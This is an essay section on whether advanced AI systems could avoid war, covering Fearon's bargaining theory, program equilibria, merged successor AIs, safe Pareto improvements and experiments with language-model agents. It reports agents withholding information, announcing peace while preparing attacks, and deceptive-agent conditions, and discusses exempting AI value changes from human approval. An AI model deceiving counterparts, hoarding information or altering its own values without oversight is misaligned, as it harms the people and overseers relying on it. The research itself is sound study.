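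Their experiment is about AI whose alignment is in doubt, but the same reasoning applies to the people who own AI. Suppose every AI is perfectly loyal and one owner in ten would treat the rest of humanity well. If a contest then leaves one owner in charge, everyone else has a 10% chance of being treated well, or less if ruthless owners are more likely to win. Solving alignment would ensure that the winner's AI obeys, which removes one of the few things that could stop a tyrant.

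*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives further reasons to fear a single power. A position that controls the world would attract people willing to do anything to get it. One organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many competing ones, so a deceptive system or a serious mistake could go unnoticed for longer. An accident or a successful attack at the centre would affect everyone. The essay also warns, as Hanson does, that rivals may attack to prevent a takeover, even if the takeover would never have succeeded.

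The essay also associates centralised rule with totalitarianism and genocide, and says that divided institutions have been more resilient, but it offers no data for this comparison. Past empires had neighbours that people could flee to and learn from. If rivalry with those neighbours restrained the empires, a global tyranny could be worse than any of them.

The best argument for keeping power divided starts from Bostrom's point that a singleton has no rival to serve as a model for reform. Suppose any power has a 40% chance of building its society on badly mistaken values. A single power then has a 60% chance of using the world's resources well. Five equal powers would also use 60% of them well on average, so dividing control does not by itself raise the average. It helps if the powers that went wrong can see a better society elsewhere and change course, or if their citizens can move there.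 That requires open borders, or at least open information, and powers that don't destroy each other first.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that in a world with several powers, dangerous technology would spread to more people, takeover attempts would be a constant risk, and self-interest could trap everyone in bad arrangements. It argues only that this option deserves more attention than it gets, and doesn't try to prove that several powers would be better than one.

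A singleton could keep some of the advantages of divided power. The essay describes seL4, operating-system software that gives each component only the access it needs, so that an intruder who breaks into one part gains little control over the rest. A world authority could follow the same principle by making its inspectors, courts and armed forces answer to different groups, and by limiting itself to preventing war and dangerous weapons. But this separation would have to withstand attempts to end it, and an authority able to detect every secret weapons project could probably also detect every secret opposition movement.

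## Whether advanced AI systems could reach and keep agreements that humans cannot

If several powers persist, coordination will be a minor problem only if their AI systems can settle disputes that people would have fought over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight. War harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects its likely result. Fearon identified several obstacles to such settlements, which advanced AI would have to remove.

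### Why rational powers fight

Suppose powers A and B dispute 100 units of territory. The winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. If one side is stronger, the range moves in its favour but doesn't disappear. When A has a 70% chance of winning and both sides know it, A expects 60 from war and B expects 20, so they can agree on any split that gives A between 60 and 80.

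This result weakens some familiar explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other, or the gains a state may well expect from a war. Fearon points out that neither explains why the two sides don't choose a deal that would spare them both the losses of fighting. He finds three explanations that could.

One obstacle to agreement is private information. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each puts its own chance of winning a war at 70%. If each expects 60 units from war after the costs of fighting, each will demand at least 60, and no deal can satisfy both. In Fearon's view, fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so each must know something the other doesn't, such as the strength of a secret weapon. They could tell each other, but neither can trust what it hears because each has a reason to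 exaggerate to get better terms.

Another cause of war is the inability to make binding promises. Suppose A and B are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year, because B is building weapons faster. A can expect 40 by attacking now. If A waits, B will expect 70 from war and won't settle for less, so A will get at most 30. Both would prefer a lasting deal that gives A 45 and B 55 to fighting now, but B will have no reason to keep it once it is stronger. They may therefore fight even if both understand the situation perfectly.

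The third explanation is that the disputed prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually pay the side that gives way, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery also needs a binding promise, since the loser may decide to fight anyway.

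### Sharing military secrets

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply this account to AI. They think AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and at binding themselves to a promise.

If A and B could each prove which secret weapons they had, each might lower its estimate of its own chance of winning from 70% to 50%. Both would then accept any split from 40 to 60 again. Sometimes the ability to prove strength is enough to reveal every power's strength. Suppose powers come in three equally common strengths, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of winning. The strongest will prove its strength to get better terms. Rivals will conclude that a silent power is one of the other two and give it a 40% chance on average. The middle power then gains by proving its strength too, so rivals can infer that any power still silent is the weakest.

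This fails when the proof is dangerous to share. For example, A may be unable to show that its weapon works without teaching B how to defeat it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can disclose information on the condition that the other side makes a binding promise. A's system would reveal how the weapon works only if B's system had bound itself to accept a settlement and never use the knowledge against A. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach agreements that waste nothing, without a mediator. Clifton and colleagues suggest that copies of the two systems could inspect each other and report only what a deal requires, much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's confidential AI delegates.

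Showing a weapon is much easier than proving that there isn't another one. Clifton and colleagues also warn that a complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on too many details to summarise. A rival might learn it only by running demanding simulations of that civilisation's behaviour. Even complete honesty would leave the problem of keeping promises, which arose in the earlier example even though both sides knew B was growing stronger.

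### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for programs to make commitments without a court to enforce them. Each player submits a program that reads the other's before choosing an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a "program equilibrium" as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

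In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build weapons, while a state that builds alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Tennenholtz's solution was a program now called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both states submit CliqueBot, both hold back and get 3. Neither state gains by switching, because if A submits a program that always builds instead, B's CliqueBot detects the difference and builds too, leaving A with 1.

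CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the code ends cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a sturdier program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot.

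Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement, and both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

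*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls a closely related theorem a proof of concept, since programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people cannot be. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes less impressive results in practice, from a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organisers of a later tournament gave players a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. A superintelligence should be far better at reading code, but it may also have to read code that another superintelligence wrote to mislead it.

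These programs also don't single out one good agreement. Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, since a state gains nothing by cooperating alone. Conditional programs can also enforce very different bargains. For example, if A and B can both bind themselves this way, they can enforce a 59–41 split as easily as a 50–50 split.

### Proof that the code is genuine

All of this assumes that the program a player shows is the one that will act. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because in practice someone may be able to question an AI but not see its internal workings. They describe partial transparency as a belief about which program the other side has submitted. If a player learns nothing from the evidence, the players face the ordinary dilemma again.

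How much proof a state needs depends on what it could lose. Suppose A can verify B's program, but B is less sure about A's. If B submits a cooperative program, it gets 3 if A's program is genuine and 0 if A is faking and builds. If B builds, it gets 1 either way, because a genuine program would build in response and a faking A would build anyway. So B should cooperate if it is more than one third sure that A's program is genuine. But if being caught unarmed means conquest, and B gets −100 instead of 0, it has to be more than 98% sure.

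Inspecting a copy doesn't provide that assurance by itself. The copy could be fake, or it could be genuine while a different system controls the missiles. When a reader raised this with Clifton and colleagues, one of them agreed that the case for optimism can seem too strong if people ignore the practical difficulties, and knew of no research on program games that explained how an agent could confirm that it had received the other's real code. They had assumed that very capable AI might find a way, but it might also find new ways to deceive.

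A trusted third party could run both systems on its own computers, though great powers may not accept anyone in that role. The powers could also inspect the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty between states that would rely on tracking AI chips and their use. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them without understanding what an AI is thinking. But a count doesn't reveal what an AI will do in a crisis, and it misses any chips made in secret.

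### Merging into a common successor

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed that two AI systems could avoid most of these difficulties by building a joint successor. It would pursue a weighted average of their goals and receive all their information and property. Companies merge for similar reasons, to save the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, but a merged company then has to keep its managers and staff working towards its goals. An AI successor would not have this problem if the two systems gave it the right goal.

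Each system would only have to check the successor while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, because both sides could watch every step. He suggested that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. If he is right, the claim that coordination will become a minor problem would be much stronger.

The two sides, A and B, still have to agree on the weights, and small differences can matter a lot. Suppose each side's value grows as the square root of its resources, and the successor divides 100 units between them. With equal weights, each side gets 50. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the successor maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x), where x is A's share, which gives A about 69 units and B about 31. If value is instead proportional to resources, the same weights give A everything. Agreeing on the weights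 can therefore be as hard as agreeing on how to divide the resources directly.

Loyal AI systems also need their owners' permission to merge. To allow a merger, A's leaders would have to hand their defence to a system that also serves B. In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that an AI that people can shut down or alter apparently could not merge with one that they can't, or with one that answers to different people. The safeguards that keep an AI under its owner's control could therefore prevent it from making the most reliable kind of agreement. The owners could design shared controls for the merged system, but they would first have to agree on who could use them and when.

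The same essay questions Robin Hanson's hope that AI systems would keep peace among themselves with laws that also protect people's property, because systems that can merge would not need such laws. Even if merging solves coordination between AI systems, people may not share in the benefits unless the successor's goals include human interests.

Two powers can also build a joint AI with the narrower task of enforcing a treaty. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems design Consensus-1 to enforce an agreement between them. This leaves each side more room to pursue its own goals than a full merger does. But the joint AI must be strong enough to stop either power from breaking the treaty, and both powers must trust its design and hardware.

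The two sides could introduce such a system gradually. Suppose each owns the same number of AI chips and gives them up in 100 equal batches, while both watch the factories that make the enforcer's replacements. If one side stops, it is ahead by only one batch, or 1% of its original total, so it gains little by breaking the treaty unless it has a secret stock of chips.

### Demands that do not fit together

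Now suppose A and B both know that each has a 50% chance of winning, neither can hide anything, and both can bind themselves perfectly. Every split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than war, but they still have to agree on one.

A might commit to accepting nothing below 59, expecting B to prefer 41 to the 40 it would get from war. B might do the same. Their demands would then add up to 118, so they would fight and get 40 each. The table shows the results if each can demand either 41 or 59 and they split the surplus equally when both demand 41.

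| | B demands 41 | B demands 59 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 41 | 50, 50 | 41, 59 |
| A demands 59 | 59, 41 | 40, 40 |

Let *q* be the chance that B demands 41. A then gets 59*q* + 40(1 − *q*) on average by demanding 59, and 50*q* + 41(1 − *q*) by demanding 41. Demanding 59 is better whenever *q* is above 10%. If each power thinks the other is more than 10% likely to demand 41, both will demand 59, even though neither has miscalculated.

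More destructive weapons don't necessarily make the powers more cautious. If war costs each side 40 instead of 10, each expects only 10 from fighting, and the range of possible deals widens to 10–90. A power choosing between demanding 11 and demanding 89 should demand 89 if it thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that the other will demand 11.

Real negotiators can choose from many demands. When the two sides are equal, 50 is the obvious one, but in other cases there may be no obvious choice. Stefan Torges argues that even superintelligent negotiators may use different but reasonable standards of fairness. In the case where A has a 70% chance of winning, the possible deals give it between 60 and 80. A's system might want to share the gains from avoiding war equally, which gives A 70 and B 30. B's system might want the shares to be as equal as possible, which gives A 60 and B 40. If A insists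 on 70 and B on 40, their demands add up to 110, more than the 100 units available.

Either system could avoid war by accepting whatever the other proposed, but rivals could then exploit it, so the system or the people who train it have a reason to insist on its own standard of fairness. Torges cites human experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, but from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. This suggests that upbringing affects what people consider a fair offer, as training might for AI. The experiments are weak evidence about war between AI systems, which could discuss their differences at length before either had to decide.

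Torges also doubts that equally informed systems must agree on the odds. What an agent should conclude from evidence depends on its prior, the belief it held beforehand. For example, A's system might start out 80% sure that a new weapon works, and B's 20% sure. If both see a test result that is twice as likely when the weapon works as when it doesn't, the standard rule for updating beliefs puts A's system at 89% and B's at 33%. More tests would bring them closer, but two powers cannot repeatedly fight wars to test their estimates of who would win.

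Torges thinks there are many reasonable priors, and that an AI's priors could depend on chance details of its training. This conflicts with Fearon's view that rational disagreement requires private information, which relies on John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. If Torges is right, then even if both sides shared all their private information, some disputes would still have no deal that both could recognise as better than war.

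Torges argues that agreeing on a standard or a prior would itself require bargaining, because each choice favours one side, and that the systems would then have to bargain over how to conduct that bargaining. He describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". The systems could sometimes avoid this regress. For example, A and B could toss a coin to choose between a 70 to 30 split and a 60 to 40 split, which gives them 65 and 35 on average, more than the 60 and 20 they expect from war. They would fail to agree on the coin toss only if at least one of them was already committed to its own standard or hoped to gain by holding out. Torges accepts that many systems might be reasonable enough to find a compromise, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

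Torges therefore thinks AI developers may be better placed to solve the problem than their future systems. Developers know less about which standard would favour them, so they have less reason to argue over it. They could train their systems to use compatible bargaining methods, or build one system together. Torges would prefer a joint system but thinks compatible methods may be easier to arrange. If one developer is clearly ahead, the next can adapt to its choice, but in a close race each may finalise its system before seeing what the other has done.

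An AI's preferences can also make agreement harder. Clifton and colleagues warn that training systems to beat one another could reward spite, because a system improves its ranking when a rival does worse. Suppose A and B each value their own share minus half of the other's. If each is equally likely to win a war, the range of splits that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. If they subtract the other's whole share, no split is better for both than war. Developers can avoid some of this by changing how they train AI, but a loyal system might also become spiteful because its owner wants a rival to suffer.

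### Races to commit first

If A commits to taking 59 and proves it before B has committed to anything, B can choose only between accepting 41 and going to war. Both powers therefore have a reason to commit first. The resulting "commitment race" could lead a system to bind itself before it has thought carefully about what it is giving up.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example in which two AI systems can each build a successor that must demand 60% of a resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has built, both might lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same.

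An AI system could promise to lower its demand if it discovers a conflict with a rival's demand. But a rival that expects this has a reason to demand more, so the system may prefer an unconditional commitment. It could also adopt a policy of never giving in to unfair demands, however early a rival makes them. A rival that knows about this policy gains nothing by committing to an unfair demand. Conflict is still possible if the rival has already committed because it wrongly guessed that the system would give in, or if the two disagree about what is unfair.

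Clifton and colleagues suggest a series of fallbacks, in which systems with conflicting commitments bargain again under different rules. This could help if both systems adopt the fallbacks before they make other commitments. The ability to make binding promises would remove one of Fearon's causes of war, but it would also let powers commit to conflicting demands and to threats they would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

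### Making a failed negotiation less costly

Even if the powers cannot agree on how to divide the territory, they might agree on what to do if negotiations fail. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea in a 2022 paper, and DiGiovanni describes several versions.

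In one version, A and B replace a real war with a simulated one. They bargain as they otherwise would, and both demand 59 of the 100 units. They then run a simulation in which each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner gets all 100 units. Each can now expect 50 units instead of 40, because they avoid the losses of a war. If their demands had been compatible, they would have divided the territory as before. They don't need to agree on a fair split. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

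The loser must still keep its promise, and the simulation must reflect the real balance of power, so the arrangement needs the same binding commitments and verified disclosures as other advanced agreements. It addresses the problem that remains once those are available.

Another difficulty is that A might raise its demand from 50 to 60 if it expects a failed negotiation to lead only to a simulated war, much as insured drivers may take more risks. If B then refuses to join the arrangement and demands 50, the two will fight a real war that A's usual demand would have avoided. A must therefore convince B that it is bargaining as if failure would still lead to a real war. To do so, A may have to prove what it would have demanded in circumstances that never arose, which is harder to check than what its program does now.

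*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) shows how programs could make such an arrangement. Each program has a default strategy and a rule for proposing improvements to bad outcomes. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If both rules propose the same improvement to that outcome, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

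Part of the original problem returns, because the two sides may propose different improvements. A might prefer the simulated war, while B proposes to keep 55 units and give A 45. Both proposals are better than fighting, but if neither side compromises, they fight anyway. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which rational parties would choose the same improvement, with each ending up no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand. When both demand 59, each therefore gets at least 41 under those conditions. That is only 1 more than each expects from the war in the example, but it would be 31 more if a worse war left each with 10.

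The guarantee assumes that the parties commit independently, know how each other's programs would have responded to different choices, and do not expect a rival that refuses the arrangement to bargain more harshly with those who accept it. DiGiovanni regards several questions about these assumptions as open.

He nevertheless expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that an early system or its overseers might accidentally rule them out. One proposed method gives an AI a "surrogate goal", a harmless thing that it protects as strongly as what it really cares about, so that rivals threaten that instead. Developers who forbid any change to an AI's values without human approval could prevent it from using this method when nobody is available to approve the change. They could keep the option open by adding a narrow exception in advance, which is a modest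 task for people today.

### Whether these abilities would arrive in time

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argues that the ability to coordinate will improve gradually and won't come automatically with greater intelligence. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than humans and far from perfect. While people were still in charge, they would not face a perfectly united group of AI systems, and they could notice the growing concentration of power and respond.

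Barnett's point is reassuring about a sudden alliance of AI systems against humanity, but less so about war between powers. If he is right, AI systems will have to manage some of the most dangerous disputes before they can offer much better treaties than human diplomats. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic war is 1% a year for ten years, then falls to 0.1% a year because AI makes treaties reliable. The total risk over the first ten years is about 10%, slightly more than the roughly 9% risk over the next ninety.

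Clifton and colleagues give two reasons why the early period could be especially dangerous. AI systems may be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even when they know how to make themselves more transparent, they may put off the work because they could fall behind a rival while doing it.

An intelligence explosion could shorten this period from decades to months, even if coordination improved gradually at each stage. It could also produce new weapons just as quickly and leave less time to test inspection methods on each generation of AI before the next arrived. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on those methods beforehand and by keeping AI systems from making irreversible commitments until both sides can verify them.

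## What experiments with today's AI agents show about cooperation

Researchers can already run experiments that put AI agents into small versions of these disputes. Each agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do next. These agents are much weaker than the systems that might one day negotiate between great powers, but experiments with them can help test whether better models cooperate more and which arrangements make cooperation more likely.

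### Draining a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents that share a reserve of electricity. Each agent represents a user with spare power by day and a shortage at night. It can charge its own battery, add power to the shared reserve, draw from the reserve or cut its own use. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running and warned that heavy use could leave less for the whole group, but did not ask the agents to cooperate.

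Once the users have spent their own power, the group still needs 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. Like a fish population, it regrows fastest at half its capacity and not at all when it is empty. A reserve of S kWh regrows each day by

r × S × (1 − S/60),

where r is a growth rate that the researchers varied to make power more or less scarce. In the scarcest condition of the main experiment, r was 0.611. A reserve of 30 kWh then regrows by 9.2 kWh, but a reserve of 15 kWh regrows by only 6.9. If the group takes 11 kWh every night, the reserve therefore shrinks faster and faster.

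Fairly small savings would have prevented this. The group had to cut its use by about 1.8 kWh a night, or a little under half a kWh per agent, out of a full nightly demand of 10 kWh. With an empty reserve, it would be short of the whole 11 kWh.

Each of the experiment's 180 runs lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. All three models kept the reserve close to half full or higher when it could regrow by at least 11 kWh a day, but drew it down when it could regrow by less. In the scarcest condition, the reserve fell to almost nothing in 29 of 30 runs.

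Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues estimated what self-interested users would do if they valued the next round's supply at 95% of the present round's. They would have preserved the reserve because they would need it later. At 90%, they would have drained it much as the AI agents did, so the agents behaved like impatient planners. Supply ten rounds ahead is worth about 60% of present supply at the 95% rate, but only 35% at the 90% rate. The researchers note that poor planning or a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows could produce the same pattern. The agents also could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

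In GovSim, an earlier simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource. Groups did better when their agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The energy experiment also shows where overuse begins and gives good evidence that the agents could have avoided it.

### Whether more capable models cooperate more

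*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and every member of the group got an equal share.

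If all seven agents are in one group, each token given returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it (1.6 ÷ 7). An agent therefore earns most by giving nothing while the others give. But if all seven give everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20. Agents could also join a group whose members can reward or fine one another. They received another 20 tokens a round for this and kept whatever they did not spend, so each could earn 52 tokens a round if everyone gave everything and 40 if no one gave anything.

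Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment that inspired this one. The reasoning model o1-mini gave only 5.4. The researchers told the agents the rules but didn't set them a goal, so the difference probably reflects the models' training more than their instructions.

However, o3-mini gave more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than it would have earned if nobody had given anything. This is probably because agents relied more on fines at the higher settings, and each fine cost the agent fined 3 tokens and the agent imposing it 1. The result for the high setting comes from a single run, whereas most models had five. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

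*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six models played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a public goods game and a game of trust, in every combination. The researchers repeated each combination three times and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. They told every agent to earn as many points as it could for itself. In single games with nothing to encourage cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

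An agent whose user wants as many points as possible should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the newer models' defection is not a sign that they were misaligned. GPT-4o cooperated partly by mistake, since it sometimes identified the best move and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

Agents' failure to share information when they lose nothing by sharing it is more worrying. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of one model tasks that required information from the other agents, and told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The agents could exchange messages freely, and they kept any information they shared. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

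The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15%. In 39% of its private reasoning notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it to bargain. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and o3 gained nothing by withholding information.

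The test does not separate the causes perfectly, because automating the requests may have changed how the agents behaved. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with success (0.16, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

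In the energy experiment, longer reasoning helped Gemini but not GPT or Grok. Under the greatest scarcity, the reserve in the Gemini runs averaged 46% below the half-full mark with little reasoning and 10% below it with more.

More capable agents therefore do not reliably cooperate more in these games. Capability seems to help most when the rules make cooperation profitable. When Tewolde and colleagues let agents hand their decisions to a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 87% of what full cooperation would have earned, while GPT-4o earned 24%.

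### Whether enforcement closes the gap

That mediator was one of several arrangements that Tewolde and colleagues designed to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. It is a program with public rules that plays for everyone who delegates to it. For example, it can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.

Another arrangement was a contract with automatic payments. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

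The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everybody defects and 100% means everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | Original mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
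| New partners, with a record of each partner's past choices | 32% | Not measured |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models reduced cooperation when nothing supported it, but made cooperation almost complete in repeated games and in games with mediators or contracts. Repeated games worked without outside enforcement as long as players were likely to meet the same partner again.

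Reputation worked much less well than theory allows. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the fuller record can support complete cooperation among rational players if future games are likely enough. But the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. So an arrangement that is sound in theory can still fail because the agents use it badly.

With contracts, the models also shared the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have got from full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56% on average, though its result varied widely, and Tewolde and colleagues observed that it was sometimes too generous. If each model had represented a different country, the country relying on Claude might have avoided a conflict but still got a poor deal.

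Small changes to the rules also helped in the information-sharing game. Yadav and colleagues added a bonus for each piece of information an agent shared, worth a tenth of a task's value. This raised o3's result from 17% of the best possible to about 49%. Brief instructions to request missing information, answer requests and immediately submit finished work raised GPT-5-mini's result from 39% to about 77%. But the bonus slightly reduced the results of Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been sharing well.

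How much communication helps is less clear. Several models did badly in the information-sharing game even though the agents could send unlimited messages. None of the experiments described here compared agents with and without messaging while keeping everything else the same.

### Agents that read each other's programs

The previous section described programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests how well current models can do this. The researchers first showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84% of the time.

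This is impressive, but a state would need more certainty before it disarmed. In the earlier example where being caught unarmed meant conquest, a state had to be more than 98% sure that its rival's program was genuine. The test also used programs from a public library, none of them written to fool an AI reader.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs could read each other's code during play. After ten rounds, each agent saw the results and the other's program, then wrote a new program. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other side, and some to use deception where it helped.

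The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to them and to the purely self-interested agents, and often wrote defences against tricks they had seen in earlier programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon stopped relying on code analysis and mostly copied the other side's previous move. This suggests that much of the cooperation came from repeated play rather than transparency.

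The researchers also simulated which kinds of agent would spread if the successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could last. In a second game, players collected coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour cost that player 2 points. Purely self-interested agents took over in this game. Being able to read an opponent's code did not guarantee cooperation.

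The experiment guaranteed that the program an agent showed was the one used in the game. Real rivals would have something closer to the partial transparency that Duclaux and colleagues describe.

### Threats in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose what to actually do. Their options ran from surrender to full nuclear war, and they could not make binding promises. The game occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

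The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. Some models announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

Conflict even escalated faster when both sides were highly credible, although Fearon's account of war might suggest the opposite, since believable signals should help rivals judge each other's resolve. A believable threat doesn't help when neither side is willing to concede, and the models had no way to bind themselves to a settlement.

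The game may explain some of this aggression. Every game produced a winner, usually by knockout, which left little room for an outcome good for both sides. Payne cites earlier research in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His game had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved better under the same rules.

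### Copies and different models

The experiments differ in who played, whose interests the agents served, and whether they could communicate or make binding promises.

| Experiment | Players | Interests | Communication | Binding promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Four copies of one model | Each agent's own power supply | None | None |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Seven copies of one model | Separate earnings, but no stated goal | No messages, but past choices were visible | None, but agents could reward and fine |
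| Tewolde and colleagues | All combinations of six models, including copies | Each agent's own score | Proposals and votes | Contracts and mediators |
| Yadav and colleagues | Ten copies of one model | The group's total revenue | Free messages | None |
| *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* | Two copies of one model, often with different instructions | Each agent's own score | Agents could read each other's programs | Each program was fixed for ten rounds |
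| Payne | Different models in 18 games, copies in three | Rival states | Public announcements | None |

Copies of an AI might cooperate better because two copies with the same instructions will tend to make the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each could reason that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and so choose to cooperate.

The results do not show copies cooperating reliably. Copies of one model drained the energy reserve and withheld information from each other. In Payne's three games between copies, neither side gave way. But most of these experiments did not compare copies with groups of different models. Tewolde and colleagues tested both, but their overall figures combine them. The results therefore leave open whether copies cooperate better than different models do.

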